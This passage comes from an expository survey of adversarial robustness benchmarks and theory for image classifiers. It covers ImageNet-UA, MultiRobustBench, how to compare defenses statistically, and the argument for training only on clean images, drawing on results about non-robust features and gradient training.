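The model's UAR is 100 × 232 / 402.3 ≈ 57.7. The same six accuracies would give 65.1 against JPEG, where the reference accuracies add up to 356.2, and 51.6 against Fog, where they add up to 449.6.

The two smallest budgets supply 150 of the invented model's 232 points, so a model can get a fair score from very weak attacks. But testing at a single budget can be badly misleading. Kang and colleagues show that a network trained on ℓ2 attacks looks robust to Elastic at small budgets and fails at large ones. They therefore chose a range of budgets for each attack, starting where an adversarially trained network still does about as well as on clean images and ending where such a network drops below 25% accuracy or the images begin to confuse people.

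### How far adversarial training transferred in 2019

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. They trained them against eight attacks (the six above plus ℓ∞ and ℓ2) at various strengths. The budgets in the table assume pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR on ℓ∞ | UAR on ℓ2 | mUAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
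| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training transfers to attacks outside the training set. Training on ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 4 tripled the score on the six held-out attacks. Larger budgets did not raise it further. At a budget of 32, the network still scored 88.1 on ℓ∞ attacks, but its score on the held-out attacks had fallen to 31.8, nearly as low as with the weakest ℓ∞ training. Testing only on ℓ∞ attacks would not have revealed this decline.

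Training on ℓ2 worked better, with a best score of 50.7. It helped substantially against every held-out attack except Fog. These attacks included snow and warping, which look nothing like an ℓ2 perturbation. Networks trained directly on one of the attacks still did much better on that attack, scoring over 80 and often over 90.

Adding attacks to the training set barely helped in one case and hurt in another. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together doubled the computation and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on Elastic at a budget of 4 gave a UAR of 81 on Elastic and 36 on ℓ∞. When Kang and colleagues added ℓ∞ training at a budget of 8, the score on Elastic fell to 65 and the score on ℓ∞ didn't improve.

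Kang and colleagues also tested networks trained without adversarial examples. These networks had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers restricted the predictions to the 100 classes in the test.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | UAR on ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.2% | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| The same, with images in altered artistic styles | 94.6% | 2.9 | 14.6 |
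| The same, with Gaussian noise on small patches | 93.6% | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| The same, with AugMix | 95.1% | 6.1 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 95.9% | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| The same, with about a billion extra images | 97.1% | 3.0 | 19.0 |

In 2019, AugMix, which trains on blends of several randomly altered copies of each clean image, raised the overall score by 10 points without lowering clean accuracy. The score on Elastic rose from 24.9 to 38.8, but the score on JPEG stayed at 1.8. Every adversarially trained network in the earlier table scored higher overall, even the one trained at the smallest ℓ∞ budget.

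### The larger version of ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. It now has 19 attacks on the full set of 1,000 classes. Eight make up the test. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain, and four new attacks overlay wood grain, shift color channels within horizontal bars, cover the picture with colored polygons ("Kaleidoscope"), or make it look coarsely pixelated. The other eleven are for tuning a defense's settings, so a developer who needs an attack to choose a noise level doesn't have to use one from the test.

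The new score, UA2, averages accuracy under the eight attacks at one medium strength and uses no reference networks. The ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
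| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The top model, DINOv2, was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs, with no adversarial examples. It is also a bigger network than the adversarially trained ViT-base ranked just below it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The two models are weak against different attacks. DINOv2 scored 46.2% under Kaleidoscope and 14.3% under JPEG, while the ViT-base scored 8.1% and 52.6%. The adversarially trained model would have ranked first if the benchmark had included two more attacks like JPEG.

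This is still a better result for clean training than the one from 2019. Although ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measurable robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, it beats both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unseen attacks. But the best model on the list misclassifies nearly three out of four attacked images.

Kaufmann and colleagues again found that ℓ2 training transferred better to unseen attacks than ℓ∞ training on ImageNet. The advantage may depend on the amount of data. With a very large set of synthetic training images for CIFAR-10, the two networks scored about the same, 51.2% with ℓ2 training and 51.5% with ℓ∞ training.

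Some forms of adversarial training aim for transfer directly. Perceptual adversarial training measures the size of a change by how much it alters the internal features of another image network, a distance called LPIPS that tracks human judgment better than ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Dai (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, added a theoretical argument about what makes robustness carry over. Suppose h(x) stands for the features a network extracts from an image, and S(x) for the changes allowed in training. The variation of the features is

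V = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Dai proved a bound that relates the extra error under a stronger, unknown threat model to V, and so added V to the training loss as a penalty. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the best network trained on an ordinary distance scored 22.6%. Perceptual training scored 26.2%, and perceptual training with the penalty scored 29.5%.

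### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 models under 180 attacks, covering nine kinds at 20 strengths each. The nine kinds are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, two attacks in JPEG space, Elastic, one that changes colors, one bounded by LPIPS, and StAdv, which shifts individual pixels slightly.

A model's score for each attack at each strength is its accuracy divided by that of a small network trained on exactly that attack, multiplied by 100. One ranking uses the average of these scores and another uses the lowest.

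| Ranking | Best model's training | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Lowest ratio | LPIPS attacks, with Dai's penalty | 72.47% | 3.30 |

Guessing at random among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time under any attack, so its lowest ratio would be at least about 10. All 16 models did worse than that, with warping and pixel shifts causing the most trouble. A respectable average can therefore hide an attack against which a model has almost no defense. The low scores don't show that the models fail at ordinary budgets, however, because the strongest attacks in the set have ℓ∞ budgets of nearly 0.1, about three times the customary 8/255.

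A model trained only on ℓ2 attacks and a million synthetic images ranked second by average score, with 65.44, which fits what Kang and colleagues had found. Practices that help against a known attack did not always help against unseen ones. In perceptual adversarial training, smaller ResNets generally transferred better than larger ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, mainly because robustness to the Elastic attack declined.

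Only one entry was trained without adversarial examples. It added random perturbations to clean images and penalized the network when they changed which neurons were active. It ranked third by lowest ratio, at 2.47, and in the top six by average ratio, but its clean accuracy was only 72.14%. Dai and colleagues knew of no other defense against multiple attacks that used no knowledge of the test. Their rules exclude randomized defenses and those that run an optimization loop on each image, so many methods trained only on clean images could not have entered.

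### Whole curves instead of single budgets

The newest of these benchmarks is *Adversarial Frontiers* by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), which covers 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. It tests every model on ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of changed values), whatever the model trained on. The attacks look for the smallest change d(x) that makes the classifier fail on image x. Robust accuracy at any budget then follows from one set of results:

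ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

If several attacks succeed on an image, only the smallest change counts. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to select a combination of attacks, then tested it on the other 13. Over the whole curve, the combination came at least as close to the best known attack as AutoAttack did on all 13 models for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

The robustness curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the attack budget. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the curves of a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together cross at a budget above the customary 0.5. When Scionis and colleagues changed the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

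Their own ranking divides the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model whose d(x) on each image is the largest among the tested models. This removes the choice of budget, but adding one strong model lowers the other models' scores. All 30 models used adversarial training, so for most clean-only defenses, the available evidence is a table in the paper that proposes the defense.

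### The usual comparison table

Such a table normally compares the new defense with published networks adversarially trained on a single distance. It reports results for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and often for ℓ1 or a spatial attack such as StAdv. The following CIFAR-10 figures come from *DBLP* by Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), which proposes a fast purifier. DiffPure is an earlier purifier whose diffusion model was trained only on clean images.

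| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Mean of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ with synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% | 44.30% | 60.80% | 49.10% |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% | 60.73% |

The adversarially trained network scores highest on the attack it was trained on but very poorly on ℓ1, so its mean is low. The benchmarks above found the same weakness. But the result also depends on which network the defense is compared with. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together would probably have a lower ℓ∞ score and a much higher mean, though those attacks would no longer be unseen. Comparing a defense with single-distance training tests how well robustness transfers. A user who can list the likely attacks needs a comparison with multi-distance training instead, and a paper that leaves it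 out can't support a claim about which defense that user should choose.

DBLP was trained on PGD perturbations under an ℓ∞ budget, so the ℓ∞ attack was not new to it, while DiffPure was trained on none of the three attacks. DBLP's 16-point lead over DiffPure in the ℓ∞ column therefore reflects both a better method and this extra information. The ℓ1 column is a cleaner comparison because neither purifier was trained on that attack.

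An attack's budget can affect the score as much as the choice of attack. The same ℓ∞ adversarial training recipe scores 28.98% on ℓ2 attacks in *DBLP* but 69.73% in *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The main text of *DBLP* doesn't state its ℓ2 budget, which was presumably larger. Either table alone would mislead a reader about how well ℓ∞ training transfers to ℓ2 attacks.

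### Attacks of unequal strength

Some tables compare accuracies measured under different attacks. The ImageNet table in the *DBLP* paper mixes, in a single column, robust accuracies under 40-step, 100-step and 200-step PGD, AutoAttack, PGD with averaged gradients, and adversarial examples built on another network. Most rows use a budget of 4/255 and a few use 8/255. Ranking the defenses by that column doesn't make much sense.

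Even well-regarded attacks can rank the same models differently. In a supplementary test by Reznik and colleagues, a wide ResNet-50 scored higher than a small transformer under 100-step PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but slightly lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

Running the same off-the-shelf attack on every defense can also be unfair, since it may work badly against one of them, as AutoAttack did against "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". *RobustBench* (2020) notes that some attacks may have become specialized for the same few public models because researchers kept trying new attacks on them. A fair test uses the strongest attack anyone can build against each defense, which is usually an adaptive attack designed for that defense.

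### Computing time and small test sets

An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one pass. *DBLP* reports that purifying one image takes about 53 seconds with DiffPure and about 0.2 seconds with DBLP. A fair comparison should allow the adversarially trained defense as much time per image as the purification defense, perhaps by using a larger network or a vote among several.

Slow defenses also take a long time to attack. A 100-step attack that averages each gradient over 20 random runs must run the defense 2,000 times. At 53 seconds per run, this takes about 29 hours for one image and 628 days for 512 images, not counting the extra time to compute gradients. Running many images in parallel helps, but evaluators still tend to use fewer steps, random runs or images. Cutting steps or random runs weakens the attack and inflates the measured accuracy. Using fewer images makes the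 result less certain.

If a defense has true accuracy p and the evaluators pick n test images at random, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±9.0 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.9 points |

Diffusion-based defenses are often tested on 512 images, and most figures in the *CausalDiff* comparison are multiples of 1/512. If two defenses score near 70%, each on its own 512 images, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 5.6 points, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one is better.

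Testing both defenses on the same images usually narrows the margin of error on the difference between them, because a hard image counts against both. Suppose that out of 512 images, only defense A survives the attack on 60, and only defense B survives it on 40. The other 412 images don't distinguish them. A leads by 20 images, or 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8, so the data barely favor A. This calculation requires the results for individual images, which papers rarely print. The margin also accounts only for the random choice of images. If the attack was too weak, testing on all 10,000 images will shrink the margin but still make the defense look more robust than it is.

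### Mean, worst attack and worst case for each image

Suppose two defenses each face three attacks on the same 100 images, with these invented results:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Spatial | Mean | Worst attack | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 70 | 66 | 38 | 58 | 38 | 38 |
| Defense B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

A has the higher mean accuracy, but B has the higher accuracy under its worst attack. The last column counts the images that a defense classifies correctly under every attack, which is 38 for A and 20 for B. The images that A classifies correctly under the spatial attack are also ones it classifies correctly under the other two. B fails on a different set of images under each attack, so 80 of the 100 images are misclassified under at least one.

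The first three columns don't determine the last. With accuracies of 50, 50 and 50, the number of images classified correctly in all three cases could be anything from 0 to 50.

Each figure assumes a different attacker. The mean is the expected accuracy against someone who picks one of the three attacks at random. The accuracy under the worst attack applies to someone who must use one method for all images. The last column is the accuracy against someone who can try every method on each image and keep whichever works. Anyone with white-box access can do this, so the number of images classified correctly under all three attacks is the most suitable measure for a universal defense.

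Dai and colleagues point out a drawback of this measure. If the list includes an attack that no known model can resist, every defense scores close to zero, and the measure can't separate good defenses from bad ones. Dividing by the accuracy of a specially trained network, as UAR and MultiRobustBench do, corrects for this but can inflate the ratio when that network's own accuracy is very low. At the largest JPEG budget in ImageNet-UA, the reference accuracy is 1.1%, so a model that got 2.2% right would have a ratio of 200% if it were computed for that budget alone. UAR avoids this problem by adding up the accuracies before dividing, so this budget contributes only 1.1 of the 356.2 points in the denominator.

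## The argument for training on clean images only

Most networks in these benchmarks trained on attacks, and they do best against the attacks they trained on. The case for leaving attacks out of training altogether rests on four claims:

1. Attackers can use attacks that nobody has published or trained against.
2. Adversarial training costs a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy.
3. A defense fitted to no attack favors none.
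4. Clean images hold enough information to learn a robust classifier, since people learn to see from them.

The claims about attackers, computation and favoritism are reasons to want a defense trained only on clean images. Whether such a defense can work depends mainly on the claim about information, which most of the theory addresses.

### Attackers can use new attacks

Defenders usually can't control which methods attackers use. To help work out the consequences, a framework by Dai distinguishes the source threat model S, which the learner trains against, from the target threat model T, which the attacker uses. For a classifier f, L_S(f) and L_T(f) are the average losses after the worst change that each threat model permits.

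If S includes every change in T, the maximum over T can't exceed the maximum over S, so L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f). A network that resists every change in S therefore resists any attack algorithm that stays inside S, even one not yet invented. Dai uses "unforeseen" only for the harder case in which T contains all of S and more.

One reply to the claim about new attacks is to train against a very large set S of changes, and perceptual adversarial training goes in this direction. But the network learns to resist only the changes that the training attack finds, which may not be the worst ones. Larger sets also reduce clean accuracy, as in Hou and Liu's experiment, and a large enough set contains changes that turn one class into another. The defender therefore has to leave some changes out of S, and an attacker can use those.

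Even so, new attacks are a reason to test on unseen attacks, but they don't necessarily justify leaving known ones out of training. Many attackers will probably reuse published tools, and a defender who ignores those tools gives up useful information. In the ImageNet-UA benchmark, training on known attacks also helped against unknown ones, at least at moderate attack budgets. Anyone who cites new attacks as a reason for clean-only training also has to show that fitting a defense to known attacks takes too many resources or leaves it weaker elsewhere.

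### What adversarial training costs

The most robust networks need far more images, in addition to roughly nine times as much computation per training round. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the dataset's own training set. This took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

They also fitted formulas that predict the loss from the network's size N, the number of training images D and the quality of the images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one formula reduces to

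L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. They therefore predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about where people score, and that reaching this level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-center GPUs. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could be far off. Past training also used more computation than necessary, since they matched the previous best model with 20% less.

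If 10³⁰ operations keep 25,000 GPUs busy for 3,000 years, the existing model's 10²¹ operations keep one GPU busy for about four weeks (at full speed, which real training doesn't reach). For images of 32×32 pixels, the amount of computation is therefore a weak argument against adversarial training as it stands, though it is a much better argument against expecting the same method to close the remaining gap.

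The loss of clean accuracy affects every user, including those who never face an attack. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to a similar ordinary network | Mean gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
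| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

Comparing an adversarially trained network with a similar ordinary one gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images than comparing it with the best ordinary networks, which also differ in design and often in training data. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related architecture. When only exact matches are counted, the mean gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

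Recent robust models lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust ℓ∞ models average 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network, and Wu and colleagues' vision transformer is within four points of that network. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ten most robust models still trail by about 21 and 13 points, respectively.

Clean-only methods avoid the computation needed to generate attacks, but they may have other drawbacks. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) describe a CIFAR classifier trained without attacks for 400 rounds of pretraining and 400 of fine-tuning. They measured much less training computation than for representative adversarially trained models, though they warn that the systems differ too much for a fair comparison of efficiency. Their classifier also has lower clean accuracy than large adversarially trained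 networks.

Purification moves computation to test time. At the 53 seconds per image reported for DiffPure, four weeks of GPU time is enough to purify about 45,000 images, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different hardware and possibly different image sizes, but it suggests that a busy service could use more GPU time purifying images than it would have used on adversarial training. Other defenses rely on a large pretrained network, such as DINOv2. That network is already trained and many applications share it, so a user may reasonably ignore the compute used to train it, but a researcher comparing methods has to count it.

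### Favoring no attack

An ordinary network is not fitted to any attack, yet PGD at 8/255 reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. A defense that is not fitted to any particular attack can therefore still fail against all of them, and it is useful only if its accuracy under attack is high enough.

There is some evidence that a defense trained only on clean images can have similar accuracy across attacks and still be accurate enough to be useful. In *DBLP*'s comparison, DiffPure's accuracy varied much less across the three attacks than the adversarially trained network's. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker might therefore prefer DiffPure, while one who expects mainly ℓ∞ attacks would choose the adversarially trained network, provided the attacks on both defenses were equally strong.

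Clean-only training is also probably not neutral. Training with Gaussian noise favors some threat models, and the architecture can too. For example, an architecture that averages neighboring pixels handles isolated changes better than broad ones. In Tramèr and Boneh's simple model, a classifier cannot resist both the ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ1 attack. Someone who trains only on clean data also chooses between them, perhaps without noticing.

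A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. If no attack influenced a defense, its accuracy on a list of attacks is fair evidence of how it will do against other attacks of the same kind. An adversarially trained network's accuracy on its own training attack doesn't provide that evidence. Avoiding the influence of attacks makes the test results more informative, but it doesn't make the defense stronger.

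### Learning from clean images, as people do

People learn to recognize cats without seeing adversarial images of them, and perturbations that fool a network rarely fool people. Clean experience therefore seems to be enough to make at least one kind of learner robust, although the comparison between people and networks has several weaknesses.

People learn from years of seeing a moving world with two eyes, walking around objects and picking them up, not from 50,000 labelled photographs. Their brains also have a long evolutionary history. Even if this experience contains what a learner needs for robustness, a collection of small still pictures may not.

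People also face much weaker attacks. A white-box attacker computes gradients through the network under attack, and nobody can do this with a brain. Reznik and colleagues mention that human vision may have its own weak points, which remain hidden because researchers can't easily target an individual observer. When researchers show people perturbations computed on a network, they are testing how well an attack transfers, and some attacks do. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small perturbations fooled people who had little time to look. In other experiments, perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people even without a time limit.

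The study by Reznik and colleagues bears on whether robustness and human-like vision go together. They made pictures targeting four networks, then tested 17 other robust ImageNet models on the same pictures. On average, these 17 models agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more closely with people. The four targeted networks did no better on choices that participants marked as certain, where their agreement stayed between 48.0% and 52.6%, compared with about 93% for the majority of other participants.

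All 21 models were adversarially trained, so the study is not direct evidence about networks trained only on clean images. But it suggests that human vision is a poor guide to how networks reach high accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, and that clean-only training might not raise that accuracy even if it made a network see more like a person. Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as one way to bring networks closer to human categories, but nobody had tested this at ImageNet scale.

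The human example makes it plausible that some learner can become robust from clean experience, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent on labelled photographs can. Simple mathematical models give more definite answers.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are useful but fragile patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives the example of a dog's nose. A feature that responds to the dog's whole shape may be robust, while one that responds to the texture of its nose may not be. The shape and the texture appear together in clean photographs, so a network can classify well using either.

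*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model to show how much such features matter. Like Tramèr and Boneh's later model, it has one strong number and many weak ones. The strong number x₁ equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability 95%. Each of the d = 3,072 weak numbers, as many as the values in a CIFAR image, comes from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√3,072 ≈ 0.054.

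The sign of a single weak number gives the right label about 52% of the time. The average of all 3,072 numbers has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η ≈ 0.108 can again make the weak numbers correlate with the other label. The sign of their average then gives the correct label only 0.1% of the time, while the sign of x₁ stays the same.

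| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average of the weak numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% |

Could a cleverer classifier combine the two and get the best of both? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can't. If x₁ is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

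For p = 95%, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The reason is easiest to see for the classifier with 99% clean accuracy. On clean data, x₁ conflicts with the pattern of the weak numbers in 5% of cases, and following x₁ is then a mistake. A classifier that errs on only 1% of examples can follow x₁ in at most one fifth of these conflicts. The attack reverses the weak numbers, so 95% of attacked examples show exactly this kind of conflict, but now x₁ is right. The classifier still follows it in at most one fifth of them, which gives 95% / 5 = 19%. (In the other 5% of attacked examples, all the evidence points the wrong way. A classifier that got those right would lose too much clean accuracy to come out ahead.)

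The limit applies to every classifier, however much data it was trained on. In this model, gaining the last few points of clean accuracy destroys robustness, and ordinary training does this. Tsipras and colleagues prove it for linear classifiers trained with the standard support vector machine loss, assuming slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p of at most 97.5%. Ordinary training then gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, while training on the worst-case loss gives accuracy p in both cases.

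They conclude that adversarial training is necessary in this setting, but the theorem compares only two ways of training. They used a third in their own experiment with handwritten digits, where ordinary training on only the features that correlated fairly well with the label produced a robust classifier. The same would work in the model, where the correlation with the label is 0.9 for x₁ and about 0.05 for each weak number. Measuring these correlations on clean data and dropping the weak numbers would give 95% robust accuracy without computing an attack.

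However, dropping the weak numbers relies on a guess about the attacker. It would be wrong against an ℓ1 attacker who flips x₁. Clean data show how features relate to labels, but not which features an attacker can change. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) also traces the trade-off in its models entirely to non-robust features. It leaves open how to identify those features and what could replace them without losing accuracy.

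Photographs might contain better robust features than x₁, in which case robustness would reduce clean accuracy less. Tsipras and colleagues note that people might seem to be evidence of this, but that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. The gaps in clean accuracy that Bunzel measured would fit such a trade-off, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that current adversarial training is not very good.

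A robust solution may also take more data to find. *Robust Alignment* (2026) considers a model in which two classes form bell-shaped clouds. Learning to resist ℓ∞ changes there takes more labelled examples than ordinary learning, by a factor of about √d / log d, where d is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs the factor is roughly seven, ignoring constants. Unlabelled examples, on the order of √d more, can replace the extra labelled ones. This is encouraging for clean-only training because unlabelled photographs are cheap and plentiful.

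### Gradient training can miss a robust network

In some datasets, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, so no trade-off stands in the way. Training can still end at a fragile network. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for networks with two layers,

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Their m training points have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the angle between any two is close to 90 degrees.

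A simple robust network for such data has one neuron per training point, with weights wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bias bⱼ = −1. If the points are exactly orthogonal, neuron j receives 2 − 1 = 1 on its own point and −1 on every other point, so only one neuron is active at each training point. An ℓ2 perturbation must be longer than about √d/4 to change the network's answer at a training point.

Gradient training ends up somewhere else. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had established that once the training loss is small enough, gradient flow moves toward a solution (more exactly, a stationary point) of the following problem:

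minimize ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the data, which helps robustness. Vardi and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold for their networks. At every stationary point of the problem, a single perturbation z, proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and with a length of order √(d/m), reverses the network's answer at every training point when subtracted from the points of one class and added to those of the other. When m is close to d, the length of z doesn't grow with d, while the robust network tolerates changes of order √d.

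*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training points to new examples. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centers, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies new examples well, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all of them. A robust network also exists, and changing its classification takes a perturbation of at least √d/8.

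Frei and colleagues explain the fragility with a linear classifier that adds up the directions of all the clusters. Suppose d = 3,072 and there are 100 clusters with orthogonal centers of length √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The classifier has weights w = Σ_q y_q μ_q / d, where μ_q is the center of cluster q and y_q is its label, +1 or −1. Its score at each center equals the label. The length of w is √(100/3,072) ≈ 0.18, so moving 1/0.18 ≈ 5.5 from a center in the right direction brings the score to zero. But any two centers are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest center would tolerate moves of up to 39. The attack changes the input by only about 0.55 along each of the 100 directions, but the linear classifier adds these changes up, as in the cat-and-dog example. The trained ReLU networks aren't linear, but Frei and colleagues prove that these networks are still sensitive to all the clusters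 at once.

Widening the network doesn't help, and the result doesn't depend on the initial weights. However, Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a robust classifier from the same clean data. So the theorem supports the claim that clean data can be sufficient, but it also shows that a standard learning method can fail to learn a robust classifier from them.

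Even when gradient descent converges to the most robust solution, it may take a very long time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. The trained boundary approaches it, but for almost all initial weights the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This rate describes the final stage of convergence, and a network whose boundary starts near 0 already has close to the best margin.

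### A changed activation function

If the trouble comes from networks that average clusters, a different network might avoid it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider K clusters in two classes, with orthogonal centers of length 1. They replace ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU", or pReLU. For an input of length 1, the output of a neuron w is

ReLU(w · x) × [cosine of the angle between w and x]^(p−1)

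With p = 1 this is ordinary ReLU. Larger values of p reduce the output of neurons that don't point closely at the input. Suppose one class has six clusters, and a neuron of length 1 points in their average direction. Its cosine with each center is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, so an ordinary ReLU outputs 0.41 for each of them. With p = 3, the output drops to about 0.07, while a neuron that points straight at one center outputs 1 for that center with either value of p. Pointing in the average direction is then a poor way to lower the training loss, so the neurons tend to turn toward individual clusters.

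For ten clusters, a classifier based on the two class averages fails at an ℓ2 perturbation of about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. A classifier based on individual clusters withstands perturbations up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two cluster centers. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved this only for classifiers they had constructed by hand, and conjectured that training would produce them. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions and ten clusters were consistent with the conjecture. Min and Vidal (2025) proved it for pReLU with p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. (GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, which describe data from several bell-shaped clusters.) They also proved that no classifier can be appreciably more robust. In an experiment with 20 clusters, pReLU with p = 3 came close to this robustness, while a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network,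 a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to reach it.

The results depend on quite specific assumptions.

| Theorem | Data | Network and training | Result for ℓ2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
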